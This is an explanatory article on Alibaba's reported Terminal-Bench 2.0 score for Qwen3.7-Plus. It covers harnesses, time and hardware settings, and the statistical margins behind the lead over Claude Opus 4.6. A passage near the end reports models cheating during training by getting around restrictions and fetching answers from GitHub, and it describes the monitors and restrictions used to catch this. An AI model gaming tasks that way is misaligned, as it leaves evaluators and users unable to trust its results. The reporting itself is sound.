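# Qwen3.7-Plus benchmark results against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Chinese rivals

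## What did Alibaba release, and what does Terminal-Bench measure?

Qwen3.7-Plus is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on 1 and 2 June 2026. It reads text, images and video, and Alibaba presents it chiefly as a model for computer tasks such as writing code, running commands and clicking through screens. Alibaba published its results on many tests alongside those of several other models. The best-known result is from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks at the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. Alibaba reported 70.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic.

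The reported score is 4.9 percentage points higher, but how much that gap shows about the two models depends on how the testers ran the test. The software around the model, the time allowed for each task and the power of the computer can all change the result, and scores for the same model have differed by more than twice that gap.

### The model and its relatives

Digital Applied's *Qwen 3.7 Plus* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the model, says a preview first appeared around 14 May on the leaderboard of Arena. Visitors to that website compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By 19 May, previews of both Qwen3.7-Plus and a sister model, Qwen3.7-Max, were live on Arena and on Alibaba's own chat site, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba hints Qwen3.7 AI model launch to step up AI race* (2026). General release followed on 1 June, and the Qwen team announced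 it on X the next day, as the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported.

The model takes in text, images and video but produces only text. Its context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, is 1,000,000 tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud's official specification, *qwen3.7-plus*. (A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word.) Customers can use the model only through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to a cloud service. Alibaba has not released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so outsiders cannot run a copy on their own machines. They have to check benchmark results through the API, at whatever speed it offers.

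Alibaba Cloud unveiled Qwen3.7-Max in May. It costs more than Qwen3.7-Plus and accepted only text at launch. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes Plus as the same text model with vision built on top. According to Alibaba Cloud, a version of Max dated 8 June also takes images and video.

Qwen3.7-Plus directly succeeds Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* recommended as the flagship Qwen model in April 2026. Qwen3.6-Plus already accepted images and videos of up to two hours, and had the same million-token window. The closed weights also continue an existing practice. Alibaba became known in AI for models that anyone could download, but according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, since late 2025 it has kept its strongest models closed and released the weights of smaller ones.

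The models that Alibaba's tables set beside Qwen3.7-Plus include:

- Qwen3.6-Plus, Alibaba's own previous model
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek
- GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI
- Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI
- Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic
- GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT
- Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, which appears in the comparisons on images and screen operation

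### Agents, harnesses and thinking mode

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs another program to open files or start programs for it. This other program, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model its task, runs the commands the model writes, and sends back the output. A model running in this loop, where it issues a command or a click, receives the result and then chooses the next step, is called an agent.

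In one of Alibaba's demonstrations, The Decoder reports, an agent using Qwen3.7-Plus spent more than eleven hours building an app for learning English vocabulary. It made over 1,000 calls to the model, wrote more than 10,000 lines of code, and tested the app by operating its screens. Alibaba's main selling point for the model is that it combines typed commands and screen clicks in one loop, but Terminal-Bench tests only the typed commands.

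Many current models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before answering. Qwen3.7-Plus's specification allows up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning, twice the maximum length of the answer itself. Reasoning often improves results on hard problems, but it takes time, which is a disadvantage on a timed test. The preserve_thinking option keeps reasoning from earlier turns in the model's context, and the Qwen team recommends it for agents. Two testers can therefore get different behaviour from the same model if only one of them changes a default setting.

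### One task from start to finish

Each Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction, a container, automatic tests, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). A container is a sealed-off simulated computer with its own files and programs, so an agent can break things inside it without harming anything outside.

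The *Terminal-Bench 2.0* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests other firms' models, reproduces the instruction for one of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The agent must use fastText, free software for sorting texts into categories, to train a model on a folder of reviews from Yelp, a website where customers give businesses one to five stars. The instruction doesn't explain how to do this. The agent must save the model as model.bin in a particular folder, and the file must be smaller than 150 MB. The model must predict the star rating correctly for at least 62% of a private set of Yelp reviews, compared with about 20% for blind guessing.

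Terminus 2, the plain harness from the makers of Terminal-Bench, sends the model the instruction and the current contents of the terminal. The model replies with a batch of keystrokes in a fixed format. The harness types these into the terminal, waits, and sends back what appears on the screen. This cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or time runs out. No human steps in. Harbor's official description, *Terminus-2*, emphasises that the terminal is the agent's only tool. The model has no separate function for editing a file or searching a folder, so it has to do everything by typing into the terminal. If a reply breaks the format, the harness repeats the request with a warning, so formatting errors use up time.

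In long attempts, the record of commands and output can outgrow the model's context window. When fewer than 8,000 tokens remain free, Terminus 2 by default compresses the record using three calls to the model. In the first call, the model summarizes the record. In the second, it receives only the summary and lists questions about what is missing. In the third, it answers those questions from the full record. The agent then continues with only the instruction, the summary and the answers, so it loses the remaining detail.

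The GitHub user tfidfwastaken (2026) posted a log of an attempt at the Yelp task from 5 May 2026, titled *Context Lens export for 663d455e ATIF trajectory*. The attempt used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as the harness, so the details differ from a Terminus 2 run, but the loop is the same. The agent had one hour, one processor and 4 GB of memory. Its first command searched too much of the disk and ended in an error. The second found the data and showed that fastText was not installed. The third showed that there were 650,000 reviews, each with a label from 0 to 4. The usual Python installer failed, so the agent got fastText from the operating system's package collection. It then converted the reviews into the right format and started training candidate models, checking each one against reviews it had set aside.

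About 42 minutes in, it was still testing settings on a sample of 100,000 reviews. The best candidate from that last round was both too inaccurate, at 0.599, and too big, at 201 MB. No candidate under 150 MB scored above 0.585. The two requirements conflict here because fastText can gain accuracy by using longer sequences of words, but storing them makes the file larger. A million slots of 50 numbers each, at four bytes a number, take up 200 MB. The log ends after about 58 minutes, with another training run under way and no file saved under the required name.

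Vals AI gives credit for a task only if the result passes every test, so a classifier with an accuracy of 0.61 would have scored zero. The tests check only the final state of the container, not how the agent produced it.

The time limit matters a great deal in an attempt like this one, and the benchmark's developers know it is imperfect. In Snorkel AI's November 2025 interview, *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*, Mike Merrill, one of the two lead developers, said that limits range from a couple of minutes for an easy task to several hours for a very hard one. An agent on slow hardware or behind a slow API is more likely to run out of time. A cap on the number of steps would have been fairer in that respect, but the developers wanted any existing agent to be able to take the test without modification. There is no common way to count steps across agents, some of which hand parts of the work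 to sub-agents, whereas a time limit can be applied without access to an agent's internals.

Testers can also change the limit. For Qwen3.7-Max, the sister model, Alibaba allowed five hours per task, 12 processors and 24 GB of memory, according to the settings that Tabbit reproduces. Under those settings, GPT-5.5 could have spread fastText's training over several processors in the Yelp task and used all 650,000 reviews instead of a sample. It might still have failed, but the same model would have had a better chance of passing.

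### Who built the benchmark, and how they checked it

Terminal-Bench is a joint project of Stanford University, where Merrill is a postdoctoral researcher, and the Laude Institute, a research organisation where his co-lead Alex Shaw works. Merrill traced the idea to the agents of about a year earlier, most of which moved a cursor around a screen and worked well in demonstrations but failed in real use. Language models were already good at writing code, so it seemed more promising to let them control a computer through text. Shaw had been working with SWE-bench, an older test in which a model repairs reported faults in open-source software, and noticed that its format could be much more general, since an instruction, a container and a test script are enough to describe almost any job on a computer.

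The first version appeared in May 2025 and most leading AI companies soon adopted it, but it had faults. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, gave the example of a task to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Version 2.0, which they released on 7 November 2025, dropped that task and some that had become too easy. Both people and language models checked each of the new tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, reviewers checked that each task gave the same result when repeated, had a precise enough instruction and could be solved. Snorkel AI is not a neutral observer, since it contributed tasks and part of the difficulty analysis. The aim was a test on which a sufficiently capable agent could score close to 100%. The checks missed some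 defects, and a corrected version 2.1 followed.

Nearly 100 people contributed to Terminal-Bench. Of its 89 tasks, 26 are in software engineering, and the rest cover 15 other categories, including system administration, security, scientific computing and data science. Its creators rate four tasks easy, 55 medium and 30 hard.

The main score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that pass every automatic test. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with an unmodified Terminus 2 on 36 of the tasks, and the agent solved 21, a pass rate of 58.33%. On the full set of 89 tasks, each task is worth a little over 1.1 percentage points, so Alibaba's 4.9-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to between four and five tasks. Testers usually run the full set several times and average the results, because the same agent can pass a task on one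 attempt and fail it on the next.

### Why a score belongs to a model and a harness together

The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 lists each pairing of a model and a harness separately, so there is no row for GPT-5.5 alone. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the data, says this is because the harness can considerably affect performance. Some harnesses also set the amount of reasoning themselves, in ways that testers cannot see or correct.

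GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench scores differ by as much as 11.5 points across test setups. The leaderboard lists it at 84.7% with a harness called NexAU-AHE and 82.2% with OpenAI's Codex, while Vals AI measured 73.2% with Terminus 2. The harness may not explain the whole gap, since different people ran these tests and may have used different time limits or hardware. Whatever the cause, a comparison between models needs every other setting to stay the same.

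Harbor describes Terminus 2 as a neutral test bed. It gives every model the same single tool, so no company benefits from a harness that its engineers have tuned to its own model. Digital Applied labels Alibaba's 70.3% as a result with the Terminus harness, which counts in Alibaba's favour because the score does not rely on a custom harness. Using Terminus does not determine the time limit or the hardware, which a tester chooses separately.

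The word "harness" can mislead because it has a second meaning. The Harbor project calls its software, which starts the containers and runs the tests, the "official harness" for Terminal-Bench 2.0. A company can therefore truthfully say that it used the official harness while running its model inside any agent program.

Alibaba says that Qwen3.7-Plus performs consistently in whichever harness a customer prefers, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenClaw and its own Qwen Code. The claim has some basis, at least for the sister model, Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba trained on many combinations of tasks, harnesses and ways of checking the result so that it would not learn tricks that work in only one set-up. A single score with Terminus 2 cannot confirm that this approach worked.

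Even a fair comparison covers only the kind of work in the 89 tasks. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a paper that presents a competing benchmark, argues that tasks in such tests often differ from what developers do, so a high score may be a poor guide to performance on routine work. This criticism favors the paper's own benchmark, but Shaw has noticed something similar in his own project. He told the podcast BenchTalks that he considers the tasks very good and relatively hard to cheat on, and that models really are improving at them. One would expect an agent that scores 80% to solve nearly everything right away, but in his daily programming with Claude Code he still sees needless complexity and difficulty in building on earlier work and writing secure code. A test that inspects only the final state of a container will miss many of these problems. The Yelp classifier, for example, has to be small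 and accurate, but nobody has to maintain it.

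## What did Alibaba report on Terminal-Bench 2.0?

Alibaba reported a pass rate of 70.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 67.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.4%. OpenAI had already published a higher score of 75.1% for GPT-5.4, though reportedly with a specialised harness.

VentureBeat's launch article, reposted by NextGenGadgetsAI as *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus supports text, video and imagery inputs at low cost* (2026), calls the test "Terminal Bench 2.0-Terminus". Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, which announced the Qwen3.7-Max result in May, uses the same name, and a footnote identifies the harness as Terminus 2, so the 70.3% almost certainly comes from that harness too.

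Press accounts of Alibaba's charts don't include Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.6, so the figures below for those two models are their developers' published scores.

| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.1% | OpenAI, March 2026, reportedly with a specialised harness |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 70.3% | Alibaba's own test |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9% | Alibaba's comparison, unchanged since May |
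| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7% | Moonshot AI, April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | Alibaba's comparison, same as Anthropic's own figure |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.5% | Same as Z.ai's own figure |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 61.6% | Alibaba, April 2026 |

Alibaba did not choose weak settings for its rivals. Its charts label two of them GPT-5.4 (xhigh) and Opus 4.6 Max, according to The Decoder, and the May comparison listed DeepSeek V4 Pro Max, K2.6 Thinking and GLM-5.1 Thinking, according to Tabbit. These labels describe how much the model reasons before it answers, and "xhigh" and "Max" mean a great deal. (In Qwen3.7-Max, "Max" is just part of the product's name.)

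### Where the rival scores came from

Alibaba seems to have copied most of the other scores instead of running the models again. The clearest case is its own older model, Qwen3.6-Plus, which scored 61.6% both in the June comparison and in AI Productivity's report when the model officially launched on 2 April. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 67.9% also appeared in Alibaba Cloud's May announcement, and the scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 match those their makers published. A new run would rarely reproduce one old score to a tenth of a point, let alone several.

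Alibaba's footnotes also support this. For SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Alibaba Cloud states that it corrected faulty tasks and evaluated all the compared models on the corrected set. Its Terminal-Bench note contains no such statement, so the time limit and hardware listed there probably describe only the tests of Alibaba's own model.

If so, the comparison combines results from several companies, which tested at different times and chose their own settings. Claude Opus 4.6 might have scored higher or lower than 65.4% on Alibaba's machines. The comparison with Qwen3.6-Plus is a little more reliable because Alibaba produced both scores, though it may have changed its settings between April and June. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 8.7 points higher than Qwen3.6-Plus, or nearly eight of the 89 tasks.

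VentureBeat probably made a mistake in giving Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 63.5%, in an article reposted by NextGenGadgetsAI. Google's own figure is 68.5%, according to *Terminal-Bench Hard*, a list of scores on the AI tool directory There's AI For That. Vals AI measured 67.42% for a preview version of the model with Terminus 2, which also suggests that 63.5% is too low. The writer may have copied GLM-5.1's score from a neighbouring column or misread an 8 as a 3. With Google's figure, Qwen3.7-Plus leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.8 points instead of 6.8.

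### Is GPT-5.4 ahead?

OpenAI's 75.1% for GPT-5.4 is 4.8 points above Alibaba's score for Qwen3.7-Plus, and the gap between Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 is almost the same size. Taken at face value, the three scores make GPT-5.4 the best of these models at terminal tasks.

The 5 March 2026 date for OpenAI's score comes from There's An AI For That, which is not a reliable source. The site calls the test "Terminal-Bench Hard" and describes it as the hardest part of the benchmark, but its GPT-5.4 score is the one OpenAI published for version 2.0. It also dates a GLM 4.6 score to 30 September 2025, more than a month before version 2.0 came out, and lists no harness for GPT-5.4.

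The harness could account for much of GPT-5.4's lead. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% with Terminus 2, a difference of 5.2 points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 also score higher with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Terminus 2, by 4.3 and 2.7 points respectively. If GPT-5.4 also gained 5.2 points from a specialised harness, its score with Terminus 2 would be about 69.9%, practically level with Qwen3.7-Plus. This estimate is rough because the 5.2-point gain comes from a newer model on a corrected version of the test.

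Outside scores suggest that the difference could be larger. Vals AI runs every model with Terminus 2, and its score for GPT-5.4 is 58.43%, almost 17 points below OpenAI's. Its scores are also about 13 points below OpenAI's for GPT-5.3 Codex and 9.5 points below for GPT-5.5, but within about a point of Google's for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7. This pattern would fit if OpenAI used a harness that suited its models while Google and Anthropic used something close to Terminus 2. But Vals AI also scored Claude Opus 4.6 seven points below Anthropic's figure, so time limits, hardware or other settings may explain part of the difference for OpenAI's models too.

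It is unclear what score, if any, Alibaba's chart showed for GPT-5.4. The Decoder wrote that Qwen3.7-Plus leads on terminal work, which would be wrong if the chart had included OpenAI's 75.1% score for GPT-5.4. Alibaba may have left GPT-5.4 out of the terminal comparison or used a lower score from Terminus 2. Leaving it out would match the May announcement, which compared Qwen3.7-Max with Claude Opus 4.6 and three Chinese rivals but not with GPT-5.4.

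The two scores probably come from different harnesses, so they do not establish which model is better. A buyer who plans to use GPT-5.4 inside Codex may reasonably care more about a score from Codex than one from Terminus 2.

### What run settings did Alibaba use?

No run settings for the Qwen3.7-Plus score have been found. Alibaba Cloud's launch summary, *Alibaba Launches Qwen3.7-Plus, AI Swine Diagnosis Assistant and Model Studio CLI*, gives neither settings nor a Terminal-Bench score. It highlights the model's strengths in multi-step planning and in rewriting the small programs that run on graphics chips to run faster. The VentureBeat and The Decoder articles also give no time limit, hardware or number of repeats.

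The best available guide is the test of Qwen3.7-Max from about two weeks earlier, with its five-hour limit per task. Alibaba may have kept the same time limit and hardware for Plus, since the two models are close relatives and the test has the same name in both launches. Alibaba Cloud gives several further settings for Max:

- The model could use up to 80,000 tokens per reply. The sample configuration that Alibaba offers to users of OpenClaw, another agent program, allows only 65,536.
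- The context window was 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the model can accept. In a long attempt, Terminus 2 would therefore have to summarize the record earlier than it would with the full window.
- The temperature was 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at this value the model can take a different route each time it attempts a task. Two further limits, top-p and top-k, kept it from choosing very unlikely tokens.
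- An extra token at the start of each turn let the model decide for itself whether to reason at length, so it did not have to spend time on reasoning before every simple command.
- The published score was the average of five runs.

Alibaba also appears to have averaged several runs for Plus, because a single run of 89 tasks can't produce a score of 70.3%. In one run, 62 passes would give 69.7% and 63 would give 70.8%. Two, three or four complete runs can't produce a score that rounds to 70.3% either, but five can, with 313 passes in 445 attempts. Qwen3.6-Plus's 61.6% also needs at least five complete runs. There may have been more than five runs for Plus, since seven or nine could also give 70.3%. These calculations assume that every run included all 89 tasks.

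Alibaba also didn't mention any precautions against cheating on Terminal-Bench, though it described some for other tests of Qwen3.7-Max. In NL2Repo, where an agent builds software from a written description, Alibaba blocked commands that could download the finished software. In Kernel Bench, where agents write code for graphics chips, it restricted internet access and used GPT-5.4 to check for cheating. Blocking the internet altogether would be harder on Terminal-Bench because some tasks depend on it. In the Yelp task, for example, the agent had to download fastText.

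Alibaba Cloud reports that a monitoring system built on Qwen3.7-Max flagged 1,618 cases of this kind of cheating while models were being trained on software tasks. The system checked for patterns such as attempts to get around restrictions and find the correct answers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The company also says that Qwen3.7-Max was not trained on any of the environments in its benchmarks. Nothing indicates that Qwen3.7-Plus cheated on Terminal-Bench, but outsiders would need the records of its attempts to check.

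An outside tester could presumably use a model close to the one Alibaba tested, since Alibaba Cloud says the name qwen3.7-plus refers to a model equivalent to the version dated 26 May 2026. Repeating the test exactly would require more information. Tabbit notes that even for Qwen3.7-Max, where Alibaba disclosed much more, it did not publish all the prompts, failed attempts or random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the chance choices in a run).

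### Why did Plus score higher than Max?

Qwen3.7-Plus scored 70.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly above Qwen3.7-Max at 69.7%, even though Plus costs $0.40 per million input tokens and Max costs $2.50. If Alibaba ran both models five times, Plus passed 313 of 445 attempts and Max passed 310, a difference that could easily be luck. Plus is essentially the same text model with vision added, so their scores should be close on a text-only test.

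Alibaba's later figures, from the corrected version 2.1 of the benchmark, show a much larger difference in the other direction, with Qwen3.7-Max ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 64.0% in a table that Alibaba published with a newer model, reproduced on AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8-27B*. Qwen3.7-Max scored 74.5% in Qwen's results for another new model, Qwen3.8-Max.

Much of that 10.5-point difference may come from how Alibaba obtained the scores. The row with Plus's score names Terminus as the harness, but the row with Max's names none. The results for Qwen3.8-Max also put Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.6%, ten points above its score with Terminus 2 on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Qwen3.7-Max's score may likewise come from a more favourable harness or more generous settings.

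The table on AlphaNeural also reverses the best-known result from the launch. Alibaba reported Qwen3.7-Plus 4.9 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on version 2.0, but in this table Claude Opus 4.6 scores 78.2% on version 2.1 and leads by 14.2 points.

The corrections alone are unlikely to explain this. Repairing faulty tasks should usually make a test easier, yet Qwen3.7-Plus scored 6.3 points lower on the corrected version, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.8 points higher. Alibaba may have given Plus less time or weaker hardware than before. The Claude Opus 4.6 score is also odd because it is higher than the 74.6% that its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved with Terminus 2 on the public leaderboard.

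These doubts make 14.2 points a poor estimate of the real difference, but the reversal is still evidence against the launch result, because Alibaba published both comparisons. The company had less reason to favor Qwen3.7-Plus the second time, when it was promoting Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model that scored 73.0% in the same table. A low score for Plus made the newer model's improvement look larger.

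## Is the lead over Claude Opus 4.6 larger than the margin of error?

The 4.9-point lead is within the margin of error for judging which model is better at terminal tasks in general. It amounts to about 4.4 of the 89 tasks, which is less than the typical chance error in such a comparison. The lead might survive a repeat of the same 89 tasks under the same settings. But Alibaba and Anthropic probably used different settings, and in experiments on Terminal-Bench, settings alone have moved scores by six points or more.

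### The standard error of the lead

Buyers want to know how a model will do on their own terminal work, and the 89 tasks are only a sample of such work. Both models would have scored somewhat differently on 89 other tasks of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to this random draw.

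For one run through n tasks with a pass rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Qwen3.7-Plus, that is √(0.703 × 0.297 / 89), or 4.8 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 65.4% of tasks, it is 5.0 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 7.0 points.

The lead of 4.9 points is therefore about 0.7 of its standard error. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, which here would be almost 14 points. If the two models were equally good, a gap of 4.9 points or more in either direction would still occur by chance about half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 points in favor of Claude Opus 4.6 to 19 points in favor of Qwen3.7-Plus.

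The actual margin of error may be even larger. The usual confidence interval relies on an approximation that works well for tests with thousands of questions, but the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that it usually makes the uncertainty look much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred.

### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Both companies used more than one run. Alibaba's score is probably an average of at least five, and *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic attempted each task 5 to 15 times.

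Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of luck on a score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Terminal-Bench has fewer than a fifth as many tasks, so its single-run scores should vary more.

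But repeating the runs doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. If the 89 tasks happen to include several that suit Qwen3.7-Plus, it will tend to pass them in every run.

How much repeats help depends on how consistent agents are. An independent analysis of 52,104 attempts from the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard estimated that between 50% and 80% of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, and the rest from luck within a task. Applying that range to Alibaba's comparison, and assuming five runs for each model, gives these standard errors:

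| Assumption | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, tasks are a sample | 7.0 points | 0.7 |
| Five runs each, tasks are a sample | 5.4 to 6.4 points | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 445 attempts each, all treated as unrelated | 3.1 points | 1.6 |
| Five runs each, only these 89 tasks matter | 1.4 to 2.2 points | 2.2 to 3.5 |

The lead is less than twice its standard error, even if all 445 attempts are treated as unrelated. Treating them that way is a common mistake. A model that has passed a task once will probably pass it again, so five passes on one task tell us less about the model than one pass on each of five tasks.

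The last row covers only a repeat of the same tasks with nothing else changed. Qwen3.7-Plus would probably beat Claude Opus 4.6 again in that case, so its lead is hard to explain as a lucky run. But the lead is weak evidence of how the models would compare on other terminal tasks.

The margins on the public leaderboard are easy to misread for the same reason. TechInformed reported a score of 62.9% ± 2.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Terminus 2, and Snorkel AI describes these margins as 95% confidence intervals. The ±2.7 almost certainly covers only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, because even 445 unrelated attempts would give a margin of about ±4.5 points. Including variation from the choice of tasks would widen the margin to about ±8 or ±9. A score of 70.3% is far outside the reported range but within this wider one.

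That leaderboard score is also 2.5 points below Anthropic's own figure of 65.4%, although both come from Terminus 2. Using the leaderboard score would increase Qwen3.7-Plus's lead to 7.4 points, which is still only 1.1 to 1.4 standard errors under the first two assumptions in the table.

### Comparing the models task by task

Both models attempted the same 89 tasks, but the calculation so far treats their scores as if they came from separate sets. A task that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. A paired comparison removes this shared variation in difficulty by taking the difference between the models' scores on each task and averaging the differences. Anthropic recommends this method in its guide to the statistics of model testing.

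Suppose that each model made a single run and Qwen3.7-Plus finished four tasks ahead. It might have solved 12 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, and failed 8 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved. The standard error of the difference would then be about 5.0 points, lower than 7.0 but still larger than the lead. Or it might have solved everything that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, plus four more tasks. That would be better evidence, but if two equally good models disagreed on four tasks, one of them would still solve all four one time in eight. With five tasks, it would happen one time in 16. The usual threshold for significance is one in 20, so a lead of this size in a single run could not be significant, whichever tasks each model solved.

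Running each task several times would allow a finer comparison, because it would help distinguish a model that passes a task four times out of five from one that passes it twice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, found that in paired comparisons, random variation in a model's answers usually adds more error than the choice of questions, so repeated runs are especially useful in a paired test. But that test needs both models' results on every task, and Alibaba's comparison gives only totals.

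The analysis of the public leaderboard did have results for each task. It covered all 325 possible pairs of 26 agents. For each pair, the analyst repeatedly drew a random set of tasks, allowing the same task to appear more than once, and recalculated the gap each time. The analyst kept all attempts at a task together so that repeated attempts did not count as new tasks. The analyst also corrected for the number of comparisons, because a few of 325 gaps will look convincing by luck.

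On the leaderboard, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbouring agents were statistically indistinguishable. Only 23% of all 325 pairs were, mainly because most pairs matched a strong agent with a much weaker one. Scores from 5th to 13th place ranged from 67% to 62%, a gap about as large as Alibaba's lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

The finding about neighbours doesn't settle Alibaba's case, since most neighbours are less than 4.9 points apart. The analysis is more useful for showing that confidence intervals were only about half as wide as they should have been when they treated every attempt as unrelated. In the same data, Claude Opus 4.6 scored eight points higher in one harness than in another, so the software around the model shifted its score by more than the gap Alibaba reported between two models.

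### Memory and processors

These error margins don't cover differences in run settings. A standard error estimates how much a score would vary if the same testers repeated the test in the same way, but Alibaba seems to have compared its own result with one that Anthropic produced.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes how much hardware alone can affect scores. The company had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

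The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the limits. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount, but shut the container down as soon as it used more. A brief jump in memory use could therefore end an attempt that was going well. The leaderboard's hosting provider tolerated short overruns.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended limits to no limits. The pass rate was six points higher without limits than under strict enforcement, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100.

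Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly reduced crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in pass rate was small enough to be chance. Most attempts that crashed under strict limits were not heading toward a correct solution anyway.

Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the pass rate rose by almost 4. Only then did the extra resources make new solutions possible, because agents could install large packages, start demanding programs and run memory-intensive tests.

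In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a large set of Python data-analysis packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in tools, which needs much less memory. The tester's choice of memory limit can therefore affect which models pass.

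Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it makes the model that trails in Alibaba's comparison. But it ran the experiment months before Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Plus, and the result casts the same doubt on Anthropic's own scores. The company found the effect in several Claude models, though its size varied, and has not rigorously tested other companies' models. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the normal memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

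Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points until the testers have documented and matched their settings. Alibaba's lead is larger than that. But the three-point threshold is based on a moderate range of hardware settings, across which Anthropic's scores varied by just under two points, and Alibaba may have used settings outside that range.

Anthropic guaranteed Claude Opus 4.6 the recommended resources and capped it at three times that amount, according to Buchanan and colleagues. Anthropic's experiment found no clear benefit from extra resources within that range. Alibaba allowed Qwen3.7-Max 12 times the processing power and six times the memory that GPT-5.5 had in the logged attempt at the Yelp task.

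If Alibaba tested Qwen3.7-Plus in the same way, the extra resources probably helped it solve more tasks. In Anthropic's experiment, removing the three-fold ceiling raised the score by almost 4 points. A similar gain would account for most of Qwen3.7-Plus's 4.9-point lead. This comparison is rough because Alibaba did set a limit, and Qwen3.7-Plus may use extra memory differently from Claude.

### Time limits

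A longer time limit can have an even larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on the corrected benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, ran out of time. The share varied by harness, from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. The tests still check whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of timed-out attempts passed.

The team then gave some agents up to 32 times the normal time limit. Under the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. The extra time closed most of that gap, which suggests the model was mainly slower in Terminus 2 rather than less able to solve the tasks. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The time limit could also explain much of the 17-point difference between OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 and Vals AI's.

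Anthropic's time limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is unclear. Anthropic used the benchmark's normal limits for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to an unofficial summary of that model's results. If it also used them for Claude Opus 4.6, and Alibaba gave Qwen3.7-Plus the same five-hour limit as Qwen3.7-Max, then Qwen3.7-Plus had far more time on many tasks.

Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect. This probably happens because its API slows down when many customers are using it. A company can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its tests, but outside testers cannot easily do so.

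The best evidence of how much a Qwen model's score can depend on generous settings comes from Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model with open weights. Alibaba reported that it scored 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the test used Terminus 2, allowed three hours, 32 processors and 48 GB of memory per task, and averaged five runs.

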